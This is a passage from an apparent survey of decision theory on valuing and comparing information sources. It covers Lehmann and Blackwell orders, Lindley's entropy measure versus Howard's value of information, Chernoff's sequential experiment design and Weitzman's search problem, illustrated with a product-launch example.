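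To compare two such sources, N and M, each signal y from N is matched, in every state, with the signal from M that has the same percentile in that state. M is more accurate in Lehmann's sense if, for every y, the matched signal never falls as the state rises. With the gauges, if the true length is θ, an error of y − θ on the wide gauge corresponds to an error of (y − θ)/1.5 on the narrow one. The matched reading is θ + (y − θ)/1.5 = y/1.5 + θ/3, which rises with θ, so the narrow gauge is more accurate.

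For sources with a finite number of states and the monotone likelihood ratio property, Wang confirms that one source is more accurate in Lehmann's order if and only if it is at least as valuable in every monotone problem. Lehmann's order can also be described in terms of noise, but the noise depends on the state and tends to push signals down in high states and up in low ones. *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026) gives a general condition for when a comparison by value can be described equivalently by Blackwell's kind of noise. For any two functions V in the class that represents the decision problems, the class must also contain the function equal to the higher of the two at each belief.

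Lehmann's order does not rank the launch tests, because the launch decision is monotone and which test is more valuable for it depends on the prior.

### Many draws from one source or from another

All these comparisons are between single signals. At a prior of 0.7, the balanced test is worth more than the success-revealing one, but only if the company can run just one test.

| Number of draws (prior 0.7) | Value of balanced source | Value of success-revealing source |
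|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 16.4 | 18.8 |
| 3 | 19.6 | 25.5 |
| 5 | 24.2 | 29.3 |
| 9 | 28.0 | 30.0 |

With the success-revealing source, the company's only possible mistake is to drop a good product that has never produced a report, which has probability 0.4^n after n draws. With the balanced source, the probability of a wrong majority shrinks roughly like 0.8^n.

Moscarini and Smith (2002), in *The Law of Large Demand for Information*, found such a rate for sources in general. With two states, the rate is the *efficiency index*

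ρ = the minimum, over t between 0 and 1, of the sum over signals of P(s | success)^t × P(s | failure)^(1 − t)

For the balanced source, the minimum is at t = 1/2, where the sum is 2 × √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.8. Moscarini and Smith prove that the gap between the value of n draws and the value of perfect information is approximately c × ρⁿ / √n. The prior and the payoffs affect the constant c but not ρ. Their theorem excludes signals that rule out a state, so it does not cover the revealing sources. The direct calculation above gives those a rate of 0.4. With more than two states, the pair that is hardest to tell apart determines the index.

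In any given decision problem, therefore, the source with the lower index is better once the number of draws is large enough. When draws are cheap, the number a buyer wants is roughly proportional to the logarithm of 1/price, so it grows slowly as the price falls. At a given low price, a buyer wants fewer draws from a better source. If the price falls by a factor of ten, the buyer wants about 10 more draws from the balanced source, but only 2 or 3 more from a revealing one.

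The number of draws the success-revealing source needs to overtake the balanced one depends on the problem, and no number is enough for every problem. It overtakes at the second draw when the prior is 0.7, and at the fourth when it is 0.95. The company's strongest evidence of failure from n balanced tests is n unfavourable results, which multiply the odds of failure by 4ⁿ. Its strongest evidence of failure from the success-revealing source is n tests without a report, which multiply them by only 2.5ⁿ. After three draws these factors are 64 and 15.6. At a prior of 0.95, where the odds of success are 19 to 1, three balanced tests are therefore worth 1.8 and three success-revealing ones are worth nothing. Likewise, when the odds of success are 100,000 to 1, ten balanced tests are worth something and ten success-revealing ones are worth nothing. The balanced source is therefore not dominated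 at any number of draws.

### When large samples settle the ranking for everyone

Other pairs do become ranked when the company takes more draws. In 1951 Blackwell asked whether a source must dominate another if two draws from it dominate two draws from the other. The expert who knows the answer half the time shows that the answer is no. One consultation does not dominate one balanced test, but two independent consultations dominate two balanced tests, as this garbling shows:

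- If the expert knew the answer at least once, which has a probability of 0.75, record two results that agree with the expert with probability 0.8, and one result of each kind with probability 0.2.
- If the expert never knew, record two favourable results with probability 0.16, two unfavourable ones with probability 0.16, and one of each with probability 0.68.

If the product would succeed, two favourable results then have a probability of 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.16 = 0.64, the same as with two balanced tests. The other probabilities match too. Contrary to what Moscarini and Smith wrote, sources that can't be ranked for one draw can sometimes be ranked for n draws, even when they have no conclusive signals.

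Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2019), in *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Rényi Divergences and Back Again*, worked out when this happens with two states. They say that a source dominates another *in large samples* if n draws from it Blackwell dominate n draws from the other for every n above some threshold, which must be the same for all decision problems. Their condition uses the Rényi divergences of a source, one for each number t > 0 and each true state θ:

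R(t, θ) = 1/(t − 1) × log [ sum over signals of P(s | θ)^t × P(s | other state)^(1 − t) ]

Each divergence measures how strongly the source's signals tend to favour the true state. At t = 1, taken as a limit, it is the average log-likelihood ratio. As t grows, rare and very strong signals count for more, and in the limit only the strongest signal matters. Mu and colleagues prove that one source dominates another in large samples if and only if all of its divergences are higher, in both states. The result excludes knife-edge cases in which the strongest evidence in some direction is equally strong for both sources. Only the dominated source needs bounded likelihood ratios.

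One half of the proof shows that a source that dominates in large samples must have the higher divergences. Each divergence rises with the expected payoff in a particular decision problem, so the dominating sample must have the higher one. The divergence of n independent draws is n times that of a single draw, so the same ranking holds for single draws. The other half shows that higher divergences are also sufficient for dominance once the sample is large, using the theory of how quickly the probability of an unusual average shrinks as the sample grows.

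The launch tests fail this condition. When the product would fail, the success-revealing source has a divergence of log 2.5 = 0.92 at every t. The balanced source has a divergence of 0.83 at t = 1, but this approaches log 4 = 1.39 as t grows, so the curves cross. Mu and colleagues also define a *dominance ratio*, the largest m/n for which n draws from one source dominate m draws from another. For the success-revealing source against the balanced one, this ratio is at most 0.92/1.39 = 0.66. Replacing 100 balanced draws for every possible decider therefore takes at least 152 success-revealing draws, although a typical decider needs far fewer.

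For more than two states, Mu and colleagues found necessary conditions for dominance in large samples but could not give a full characterisation. *Blackwell Boundaries* (2026) contains a counterexample to Mu's conjecture about which conditions would be sufficient.

A company can also split its draws between sources. At a prior of 0.5, two draws from the same revealing source are worth 42, but one from each revealing source is worth only 30, the same as a single draw. With probability 0.4, the split draws produce neither a report nor an alarm, and the company's belief is back at 0.5. *Consumer theory for cheap information* (Baker, 2020) extends Moscarini and Smith's approach to such mixtures. With two states and a large budget, it is best to spend everything on the source with the most precision per dollar. With three or more states, mixing can be better, because each source can help distinguish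 a pair of states that the other distinguishes poorly.

### Picking the source once the problem is known

Wang studies a decision maker who has access to several sources, learns what the decision problem is, and then consults only one source. For example, a firm might be able to consult a credit bureau to judge defaults, an industry report to forecast demand or a technical audit to assess production risk. One set of sources is more valuable than another if, in every decision problem, its best source is at least as good as the best source in the other set.

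The launch tests are an example. Suppose the company tosses a coin to choose between the two revealing tests, and records a favourable result if it gets a report or hears no alarm, and an unfavourable result otherwise. A good product gets a favourable result with probability 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.8, and a bad one with probability 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, the same probabilities as with the balanced source. Knowing which test the coin picked cannot lower the company's expected payoff. With that knowledge, its expected payoff is the average of what the two revealing tests give, so the better of the two is at least as good as the balanced source. A company that can choose either revealing test after learning its prior and payoffs therefore never needs the balanced one, although neither revealing test dominates it.

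Wang calls this kind of lottery, in which the decider sees both the signal and its source, a *tagged mixture*. The theorem is that two sources are together at least as good as a third in every decision problem if and only if some tagged mixture of the two Blackwell dominates the third. The same lottery odds must work for every problem. The theorem extends to larger sets: one set is at least as good as another if and only if each tagged mixture of the second has a tagged mixture of the first that dominates it.

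The easy direction follows from the launch calculation. For the converse, suppose that no single odds worked for every problem. Then some finite collection of problems would rule out all odds. The decider could face these problems as one weighted bundle, making all the decisions with the same signal. By another separating-hyperplane argument, some choice of weights would make both sources do worse than the third on the bundle. But the bundle is itself a decision problem, so this contradicts the assumption that, in every problem, at least one of the two sources does at least as well as the third.

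Wang's example has three equally likely states. One source reveals whether the state is the first, another reveals whether it is the third, and the benchmark is an even tagged mixture of the two. If the decider earns 1 for correctly saying whether the state is the first, the expected payoff is 1 with the first source, 2/3 with the second and 5/6 with the benchmark. If the question is about the third state, the payoffs from the two sources swap. Each source does worse than the benchmark on one of the questions, but in every decision problem the better of the two does at least as well as the benchmark.

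The result does not hold if we consider only monotone problems and replace Blackwell's order with Lehmann's. Wang's counterexample has four ordered states, two sources and a benchmark, each with a high and a low signal. In problems A and B below, the four states are equally likely and doing nothing has a payoff of 0. From the lowest state to the highest, the payoffs from acting are −6, 6, 1 and 1 in problem A, and −1, −1, −6 and 6 in problem B.

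| Source | Probability of a high signal, lowest to highest state | Expected payoff in A | Expected payoff in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source 1 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.725 | 0 |
| Source 2 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.225 |
| Benchmark | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.15 |

In each monotone problem taken alone, the better of the two sources is at least as good as the benchmark. But no tagged mixture of the two matches the benchmark in both A and B, because it would have to pick source 1 at least two thirds of the time in A and at most one third of the time in B. The proof fails because a bundle of two monotone problems need not be equivalent to any single monotone problem.

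Wang restores the theorem by requiring one source to serve a bundle of monotone problems, provided that the posteriors of all the sources in a set can be ranked on a single scale from low to high. In a bundle that weights A and B equally, sources 1 and 2 each average 0.3625 and the benchmark averages 0.4. A firm should therefore choose the benchmark here if it must sign one contract for both decisions, but it has no use for the benchmark if it can hire a different specialist for each.

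## 1956 to 1966: measuring information by uncertainty or by better decisions

Blackwell's order does not rank any two of the three launch tests, but a company that can afford only one still has to choose. In the years after Blackwell's work, Dennis Lindley, a British statistician, compared sources by how much uncertainty they remove, whatever decision comes next. Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, compared them by how much they add to the payoff of a particular decision.

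### Lindley and the fall in entropy

Claude Shannon's theory of communication, published in 1948, measures the uncertainty in a set of probabilities by their *entropy*:

H = −[sum over states of P(state) × log₂ P(state)]

With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit and a certainty has 0. A company that gives its product a 0.7 probability of success has 0.881 bits of uncertainty. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, applied Shannon's measure to experiments. The *information gain* of a source is the entropy of the prior minus the average entropy of the posteriors:

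information gain = H(prior) − sum over signals of P(s) × H(posterior after s)

When the prior probability of success is 0.7, the failure-revealing source gives an alarm with probability 0.18. An alarm makes failure certain and leaves no entropy. If there is no alarm, the probability of success rises to 0.854, which leaves an entropy of 0.6006 bits. The average entropy left is therefore 0.82 × 0.6006 = 0.4925 bits. The prior entropy is 0.8813 bits, so the gain is 0.8813 − 0.4925 = 0.3888 bits. This calculation does not use the payoffs of launching and dropping.

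The information gain from two signals is the gain from the first plus the expected gain from the second, given the first. At a prior of 0.5, one balanced test provides 0.278 bits and a second adds 0.182, although the second test has no value for the launch decision.

Lindley also used the measure to compare sources without fixing a prior, by asking whether one has the larger gain at every prior. Blackwell dominance guarantees this, but a source can have the larger gain at every prior without Blackwell dominance, so Lindley's comparison ranks more pairs. Each of the revealing sources has a larger gain than the balanced source at every prior between 0 and 1. The success-revealing source has a larger gain than the failure-revealing one at priors below 0.5 and a smaller gain at priors above 0.5, so the comparison does not rank those two.

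Lindley defends the criterion on the grounds that an experimenter may have no decision in view and may simply want to "gain knowledge about the world". A physicist who measures a constant can't list everything that others will do with the result. Lindley (1977), in *The distinction between inference and decision*, adds that every decision that depends on an unknown quantity requires the same posterior for it, so a statistician can work out the posterior and leave the decisions to others. This is a good argument for reporting posteriors once the data are in, but it doesn't determine which data to collect. Two sources lead to different posteriors, and the source that is better for one decision may be worse for another.

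The criterion still spread widely. Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer (2010), in *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction*, describe its use in developing priors, building statistical models and designing experiments. They also discuss a version that measures how much information a sample gives about a future observation instead of about the unknown parameter.

### Howard and the clairvoyant

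*Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (Howard and Matheson, 1984) reprints the 1966 article in which Howard rejected entropy as a guide to decisions. If losing all your money on the stock market and having whale steak for supper are equally probable, Shannon's theory assigns the same amount of information to either event. Howard argued that a theory based only on probabilities cannot describe how much an uncertainty matters to someone, because it leaves out the consequences.

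Howard instead imagined a clairvoyant who offers to reveal an unknown fact, and asked how much the decider should pay. This is again the expected value of perfect information, but he applied it to one unknown at a time in a problem with several.

A company is bidding for a contract against several competitors. Its cost of doing the work is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the lowest rival bid is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. The two are independent. If the company's bid b is below the lowest rival bid, the company wins the contract and earns b minus its cost. Otherwise it earns nothing. The probability of winning with a bid of b is (2 − b)/2 and the average cost is 1/2, so the expected profit is

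(2 − b)/2 × (b − 1/2)

This is highest at b = 5/4, where it equals 9/32, or 27/96.

If the clairvoyant reveals the cost, k, the company chooses the bid b that maximises its expected profit, (2 − b)/2 × (b − k). That bid is 1 + k/2, and the expected profit is (1 − k/2)²/2, which averages 28/96 over all possible costs. If the clairvoyant reveals the lowest rival bid instead, the company bids just under that bid when it is above the average cost of 1/2, and otherwise stays out. If the clairvoyant reveals both, the company bids just under the lowest rival bid whenever that bid is above k.

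| What the company knows | Best bid | Expected profit | Value of the knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5/4 | 27/96 | – |
| Own cost k | 1 + k/2 | 28/96 | 1/96 |
| Lowest rival bid | just under it if it is above 1/2, otherwise none | 54/96 | 27/96 |
| Both | just under the rival bid if it is above k, otherwise none | 56/96 | 29/96 |

Knowing the rival bid is worth 27 times as much as knowing the cost, although the rival bid varies over a range only twice as wide. Their entropies differ by only one bit. To the nearest hundredth, the cost has 100 possible values and the rival bid has 200, so learning them takes 6.6 and 7.6 bits. Howard explains that the company can make much better use of the rival bid. Knowing it lets the company decide whether it wins the contract and at what price, while knowing the cost only moves its bid within the range from 1 to 1.5.

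The two facts are independent, yet together they are worth 29/96, more than the sum of their separate values. Once the company knows the rival bid, knowing its cost is worth 2/96 instead of 1/96. Half of this comes from avoiding contracts that it would have won at a loss. A company that knows neither fact bids 5/4 and cannot lose money, because its cost is at most 1. A company that knows only the rival bid may bid as little as 1/2, and it loses money one time in sixteen. The other half comes from rival bids below 1/2. A company that knew only the rival bid would not compete for these contracts, but the work sometimes costs less than the rival bid.

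Howard recommended the clairvoyant's price as a benchmark for real sources and compared it to the ideal engine in thermodynamics, whose efficiency no real engine can exceed. In the bidding problem, the company should hire accountants or production experts to estimate its cost only if they charge well under 1/96.

James Matheson, Howard's co-editor, applied the same reasoning to the company's own calculations in a 1968 article in the collection. Suppose profits are in millions of dollars. Building a prototype would reveal the cost exactly, but that information is worth only $10,417 and the prototype costs $20,000. A full analysis would tell the company whether its cost averages 1/3 or 2/3. That is worth $3,472 and costs $3,000, which leaves $472. The company could also run a rough simulation, which gives it a few random draws from the distribution that the full analysis would find. Three draws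 are worth $2,270 and cost $1,450, which leaves $820. The simulation is the best option in the bidding example, even though it gives the least accurate picture of the cost.

### The two measures in the launch decision

Here are the two measures for the launch tests at a prior of 0.7:

| Source (prior 0.7) | Information gain in bits | Value to the launch decision |
|---|---|---|
| Failure-revealing | 0.389 | 18 |
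| Success-revealing | 0.302 | 2 |
| Balanced | 0.236 | 10 |

Both measures rank the failure-revealing test first, but they rank the other two sources differently. If the failure-revealing test is unavailable, a company that follows Lindley's criterion picks the success-revealing test and gives up 8 in expected payoff.

The success-revealing source produces a report with probability 0.42. The report removes all 0.881 bits of uncertainty, which contributes 0.370 bits to the average gain, but it is worth nothing because the company was going to launch anyway. If there is no report, the company's probability of success falls from 0.7 to 0.483 and entropy rises from 0.881 to 0.999 bits, which takes 0.068 bits off the average gain. The source's entire value of 2 comes from the absence of a report, because only that signal changes the company's decision.

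Payoffs can widen the disagreement between the two measures. If a failed launch costs 300 and the prior is 0.5, the two revealing sources have the same information gain, 0.396 bits, but one is worth 30 and the other is worth nothing.

The information gain also depends on which facts count as part of the state. Suppose the company doesn't know which of eight equally good and equally likely suppliers will make the packaging. Finding out gains 3 bits, more than any source could gain about the success of the product, but is worth nothing. A defender of Lindley's criterion can reply that the supplier should not be part of the state, since nobody cares about it. That seems right to me in practice, but the experimenter then has to judge which facts matter before counting any bits, which is hard without some idea of the decisions ahead.

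Which of the two rankings people follow when they choose information is an empirical question, and experimenters have studied it since 2010.

### DeGroot's uncertainty functions

The statistician Morris DeGroot showed that both measures have the same form. DeGroot (1962), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Sequential Experiments*, started from a general uncertainty function U, which assigns a number to each belief. The information in a source is the expected fall in U:

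information = U(prior) − sum over signals of P(s) × U(posterior after s)

This is never negative for any prior and source if and only if U is concave, meaning its graph never bends upwards. Entropy is concave, and so is the expected loss from the best immediate action, which depends on the decision to be made.

In the launch example, a wrong choice costs 100 compared with the right one, so U(p) = 100 × min(p, 1 − p), which is 30 at a prior of 0.7. With the success-revealing source, U falls to 0 after a report and rises to 48.3 if there is none. U then averages 0.58 × 48.3 = 28, so the expected fall is 2. The same calculation gives 18 for the failure-revealing source and 10 for the balanced one, matching the decision values. Lindley's and Howard's measures differ only in the choice of U.

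This calculation gives the average value of a signal before it arrives. Valuing a particular signal after it arrives is harder. *Changes in Utility as Information* points out that the obvious measure, the change in the decider's best expected payoff, can be negative. If the success-revealing source produces no report, the company's best expected payoff falls from 40 to 0, although the signal has kept it from a bad launch.

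### Which measures fit some decision

The alternative is to judge both the old action and the new one at the new belief. Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, define the value of a piece of news as the expected payoff of the best action after the news, minus that of the action that was best before it, both calculated at the new belief. If there is no report, launching would lose 3.4 on average and dropping the product gives 0, so the news is worth 3.4. A report is worth 0. The average is 0.58 × 3.4 ≈ 2, as before, and neither signal has a negative value. Valuing news after the fact is also useful in itself, for instance when an editor has to decide whether to publish a finished study.

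Frankel and Kamenica then ask which formulas for the amount of information in a piece of news could be the value of that news in some decision problem. They call such a formula *valid*, and prove that three conditions are necessary and sufficient:

- News never contains a negative amount of information.
- News that leaves beliefs unchanged contains none.
- The order in which someone reads several pieces of news does not change the expected total.

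The third condition rules out some natural candidates, including the distance between the old belief and the new one. Suppose a company has a prior of 0.5 and will see both a balanced test and a source that reveals the state. If it sees the revealing source first, its belief moves by 0.5 and does not change again. If it sees the balanced test first, its belief moves by 0.3, and then by 0.2 with probability 0.8 or by 0.8 with probability 0.2, for an expected total of 0.62. With squared distances, the expected total is 0.25 in either order. Squared distance is a valid measure, but any measure that meets the mathematical definition of a distance is invalid.

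A measure of uncertainty is valid if it is concave and equals zero when the state is certain. Each valid measure has its own measure of information, whose expected value always equals the expected fall in uncertainty. Entropy pairs with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the sum over states of the new probability times the logarithm of its ratio to the old one. Variance pairs with the squared change in the mean. The equality fails if the two measures come from different pairs.

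The order condition also matters in practice when a buyer pays an expert for each piece of news, because some payment formulas may let the expert earn more by holding news back. Frankel and Kamenica show that the valid measures are the only formulas that never reward delay.

Entropy is therefore valid, which means that Lindley's criterion gives the value of information in some decision problem. *Increasing Value of Information Implies Separable Utility* (De Lara, 2025) describes one in which the decider divides a budget of 1 into bets on the states and receives the logarithm of the amount placed on the true state. The decider does best by betting on each state in proportion to its probability, which gives an expected payoff of −H. At a prior of 0.7, the bettor expects −0.881 without a source and −0.493 with the failure-revealing one, so the source is worth 0.389, which equals its information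 gain. The bettor adjusts the bets after any change in belief, however small, whereas the company changes its action only if its belief crosses 0.5.

With two states, the information gain is also a weighted total of the source's value to many deciders, one for each cutoff r between 0 and 1. Each decider acts only if the probability of success is above r, gaining 1 − r if the product succeeds and losing r if it fails. The weight on each decider is 1/(r(1 − r)), and a constant converts the total into bits. A cutoff of 0.99 therefore gets about 25 times the weight of a cutoff of 0.5. Lindley's criterion favours the revealing sources because they can produce certainty, which matters most to people who will act only when they are nearly certain, whereas the balanced test never produces certainty.

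Lindley's criterion is therefore reasonable for an experimenter whose results will serve many decisions with widely varying cutoffs, including extreme ones. For a single known decision, its weights are wrong and Howard's calculation is better. Other weights would give other valid measures, so an experimenter who wants to serve many decisions still has to say which ones matter most.

Frankel and Kamenica's conditions concern the benefits of information. Since 2003, economists have also used the expected fall in entropy to measure the cost of attention, and a measure of that cost need not correspond to any decision problem.

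Ginebra (2007), in *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment*, set weaker requirements for measures of the information in a whole experiment. Under these requirements, measuring an experiment's information is equivalent to measuring how much the likelihood ratios of its signals vary. A useless experiment has a ratio of 1 for every signal, while the balanced test has ratios of 4 and 1/4.

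### Who values information more

Howard's method can also be used to compare what the same source is worth to different companies. A test is not always worth more to a company with more at stake. At a prior of 0.5, raising the cost of a failed launch from 100 to 300 lowers the value of the balanced test from 30 to 10. At a prior of 0.75, the same change raises the value from 5 to 45. Without a test at this higher prior, the company with the smaller potential loss would launch and expect 50, while the other would expect 0 whether it launched the product or dropped it.

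One decider values every source at least as much as another does, at every prior, if and only if the difference between their best expected payoffs, V₁(p) − V₂(p), is a convex function of belief. This is because the difference between their values for a source is the average of V₁ − V₂ at the posteriors minus V₁ − V₂ at the prior. Two companies that each choose between launching and dropping can therefore be ranked only if they are indifferent at the same belief. Otherwise the graph of V₁ − V₂ bends downwards at the belief where the second company is indifferent, and the second company values some sources more.

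De Lara used this condition to prove that one problem gives information more value than another exactly when it amounts to the other plus a separate decision made in parallel. If two decisions are separate and their payoffs add, then the values of a source for the two also add, and neither is negative. For the converse, suppose that V₁ − V₂ is convex. Then it is, at each belief, the highest of a collection of linear functions. Each linear function can be read as an action with a payoff in each state, so the collection is a decision problem. Its best expected payoff is V₁ − V₂, so adding it to the second problem gives the first.

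De Lara gives the example of a diner in an unfamiliar restaurant. Someone who chooses both a starter and a dessert values information about the restaurant at least as much as someone who chooses only a starter, if their total enjoyment is the sum of their enjoyment of each course. But someone who can have either a starter or a dessert may value information more or less than the person who chooses only a starter, just as a buyer's offer for the design could raise or lower the value of information to the company. The 2025 paper also shows that if one decider values every source more than another decider does, the first also gains more from replacing any source with one that dominates it.

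People can also value information differently because some know better what to ask. Davies and Sankar (2026), in *The value of conceptual knowledge*, extend the approach of Howard and of Raiffa and Schlaifer to this knowledge. In their example, a farmer can run one trial to learn the effects of two fertilisers. If the farmer knows that both work mainly by supplying nitrogen, the best trial combines them and measures the shared effect. Suppose each effect and the noise have a variance of 1 and the effects have a correlation of 0.8. The combined trial then lowers the average variance of the two effects by 0.58, compared with 0.25 for the best trial when the farmer treats the effects as unrelated. The advantage approaches zero as the number of trials grows, because a farmer with enough data learns both effects anyway.

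## 1959 to 1979: choosing which experiment to run next

Wald's theory tells a company with one test when to stop. A company with several tests must also decide, after every result, which one to run next. If test e costs c(e), the best expected payoff at belief p becomes

W(p) = max { V(p), max over tests e of [ −c(e) + sum over signals of P(s | e) × W(p(s, e)) ] }

where P(s | e) is the probability that test e produces signal s, and p(s, e) is the posterior after that signal. Backward induction still solves the equation in principle. But the statistician Herman Chernoff, looking back on the field as Chernoff (1973), in *Approaches in Sequential Design of Experiments*, judged that it had worked only on a few rather simple problems. The launch decision is one of them.

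### The launch decision with a choice of tests

Suppose the company has a prior of 0.5 and every draw costs 3. One draw from any of the three sources is worth 30, so a company that can buy only one nets 27 whichever source it picks. The choice of source matters if the company can keep drawing. With the balanced source, the best rule is to stop at a lead of two, which nets 35.3.

With the success-revealing source, the company launches at the first report of success. Each draw without a report multiplies the odds of success by 0.4, so the company's belief in success, p, falls from 0.5 to 0.286, 0.138, 0.060 and 0.025. The next draw produces a report with probability 0.6p. A report is worth 100 and a draw costs 3, so another draw is worthwhile as long as p is above 0.05. The company should therefore give up after four draws without a report.

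| Silent draws before giving up | Average number of draws | Value | Net value at 3 per draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 30 | 27 |
| 2 | 1.70 | 42 | 36.9 |
| 3 | 2.28 | 46.8 | 40.0 |
| 4 | 2.81 | 48.7 | 40.3 |
| 5 | 3.32 | 49.5 | 39.5 |

The best rule with the success-revealing source nets 40.3, 5 more than the best rule with the balanced source. The two rules use almost the same number of draws, but the company makes a wrong decision 1.3% of the time with the success-revealing source and 5.9% with the balanced one.

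A company that can also use the failure-revealing source can do better. After one silent draw its belief is 0.286, so failure is more likely than success, and the failure-revealing test could prove it. If that test raises no alarm, the belief returns to exactly 0.5 and the company starts again. Alternating between the two tests until one gives proof takes 2.83 draws on average and never leads to a wrong decision, so the company nets 50 − 8.5 = 41.5. Solving the equation for all three sources shows that no rule does better, and that the best rule never uses the balanced test at this price. A company limited to two draws should still take both from the same revealing source.

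### Chernoff's procedure

The alternating rule picks the test that could best confirm whichever state currently looks more likely. Chernoff (1959), in *Sequential Design of Experiments*, built a general procedure on this idea. After each observation, the experimenter finds the state that makes the data so far most probable, then runs the experiment that best separates it from its closest rival among the states that call for a different action. The experimenter stops when the evidence against every rival is strong enough.

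Chernoff measured separation by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, applied to the probabilities of signals rather than of states. For experiment e, the divergence of state θ from state φ is

D(θ, φ, e) = sum over signals of P(s | θ, e) × log [ P(s | θ, e) / P(s | φ, e) ]

This is the average amount by which one run of e raises the logarithm of the likelihood ratio in favour of θ when θ is true. It usually changes if the two states swap places. For the success-revealing source it is infinite when success is true, because a report could never occur if the product would fail. Chernoff's theory needs finite divergences, so suppose that each revealing test also gives a false report or a false alarm 1% of the time. With natural logarithms, the divergences are:

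| Test | When success is true | When failure is true |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Success-revealing, with 1% false reports | 2.09 | 0.86 |
| Failure-revealing, with 1% false alarms | 0.86 | 2.09 |

Chernoff's procedure therefore runs the test that can reveal whichever hypothesis is leading, success or failure. If the test does not give its revealing result, the procedure switches to the other test, as the best rule does when the tests are perfect.

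With more than two states, an experiment that rules out one rival may be useless against another. Meeter, Pirie and Blot (1968), in *A Comparison of Two Model-Discrimination Criteria*, describe the choice as a game. Nature picks the rival that is hardest to exclude, and the experimenter picks the experiment, or random mixture of experiments, with the highest divergence against that rival.

Their first example is a set of coins, one of which has a different chance of landing heads. Suppose there are three coins, the normal ones are fair, and the odd one lands heads 1% of the time. The experimenter suspects one coin, and the two rival hypotheses are that one of the others is odd. Tossing the suspected coin gives a divergence of 0.64 against both rivals. Tossing one of the other coins gives a divergence of 1.61, but only against the hypothesis that this coin is the odd one. Choosing between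 the other two at random for each toss therefore gives an average of 0.81 against each rival, which is better than 0.64. A head from one of these coins almost rules it out as the odd one, and ruling out both leaves only the suspected coin. With four coins, the average against each rival would fall to 0.54, so the experimenter should toss the suspected coin.

### Why the procedure is good when sampling is cheap

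Let c be the cost of one observation as a fraction of the loss from a wrong decision. Chernoff's experimenter stops when, given the data, the leading state is at least 1/c times as likely as any other. In the launch example, c is 0.03, so the required ratio is about 33. Reaching the required ratio takes about log(1/c) / D* observations, where D* is the divergence the experimenter can guarantee against the rival state that is hardest to rule out.

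The probability of a wrong decision is then roughly proportional to c. The expected cost of the observations is about c × log(1/c) / D*, which becomes much larger than the expected cost of mistakes as c approaches zero. The experimenter's estimate may be wrong at first, but the expected number of observations before it settles on the true state stays bounded as c falls, so almost all the observations in a long experiment come from the right mixture.

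Chernoff proved that no procedure can do substantially better than this in one state without doing worse by an order of magnitude in another. He called the procedure *asymptotically optimal*, but Meeter and colleagues suggest that *asymptotically admissible* might be a better name, because the theorem allows other procedures to do better in some states. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) recovers Chernoff's lower bound as a special case of a general limit on sequential procedures. Its argument also implies that when all divergences are finite, no procedure with a finite average number of observations can be free of error. The company that alternates between the two perfect tests is an exception only because those tests have infinite divergences.

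### Where the procedure does badly

The theorem gives little information about short experiments. Chernoff pointed out that an experimenter who follows the procedure trusts an estimate based on three observations as much as one based on three hundred. If the early estimate is wrong, the experimenter may keep running experiments that would be informative only if it were right.

Meeter and colleagues measured the loss by simulation, with 100 runs for each procedure and a stopping ratio of 99 to 1. In one problem with three coins, all three procedures found the odd coin in every run, but they differed in the average number of tosses they needed. Chernoff's procedure needed 201. A rule by the statisticians George Box and William Hill, which uses an approximation to the expected fall in entropy, needed 140. A small change to Chernoff's procedure reduced its average to 115. In the changed version,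 the experimenter tosses the coin that is currently the strongest rival instead of choosing among the others at random.

Having many states makes the early stage longer. In another simulation, normal coins were fair and the odd one landed heads 45% of the time. For a ratio of 99 to 1, the formula log(1/c) / D* gives about 920 tosses however many coins there are. The actual averages were 1,518 with three coins, 2,713 with six and 6,060 with twelve, because the experimenter spent most of the tosses finding a suspect. With twelve coins, tossing a random coin each time took 24,206 tosses, about four times as many as Chernoff's procedure.

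Naghshvar and Javidi (2013), in *Active Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, trace this weakness to the theorem, which lets the cost of sampling fall while the number of hypotheses stays fixed. In their two-phase remedy, the experimenter starts with a mixture of experiments that separates every pair of hypotheses, and switches to Chernoff's procedure only when one hypothesis has reached a set level of confidence. The first phase also removes the need for Chernoff's assumption that every experiment can distinguish every pair of hypotheses, which few real sets of experiments satisfy. Others avoid the assumption by mixing in a small amount of random experimentation. When the assumption does hold, though, a separate first phase can waste samples, and Chernoff's procedure did better than a two-phase one in the experiments in *Chernoff Sampling for Active Testing and Extension to Active Regression*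 (2020).

Albert (1961), in *The Sequential Design of Experiments for Infinitely Many States of Nature*, extended Chernoff's result to infinitely many states, but a problem arises when the states form a continuum. If the question is whether one drug works more often than another, the two drugs could be almost equally good, and the closest rival state is then almost identical to the true one. The divergence between them falls to zero at the boundary, where the drugs are equally good, and the optimality result fails there. Later versions assume a zone of near-equality in which either answer is acceptable.

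Experiments also differ in price. Chernoff remarked that one should then compare information per unit of cost, and *Active Sequential Hypothesis Testing with Non-Homogeneous Costs* (2025) bases a method on this remark. The experimenter picks the mixture of experiments with the highest ratio of average divergence to average cost, measured against the rival hypothesis that makes this ratio lowest, and stops when the posterior probability of one hypothesis passes a set level. Suppose the imperfect success-revealing test costs 9 and the balanced one costs 3. When success is the leading hypothesis, the first provides 0.23 of divergence per unit of money and the second provides 0.28, so the company should use the balanced test, although one run of the other is more than twice as informative.

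### Weitzman's boxes

All of Chernoff's experiments concern the same unknown state. In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979), the economist Martin Weitzman studied a problem in which each source has its own unknown, and learning about one reveals nothing about the others. A searcher, Pandora, faces several closed boxes. Box i contains a prize x whose distribution she knows, and it costs c to open the box and see the prize. She can open boxes in any order, stop whenever she likes, and keep the best prize she has found. Job offers, shops with unknown prices and competing technologies for the same product fit this description.

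Weitzman's solution gives each box a *reservation value* z, which solves

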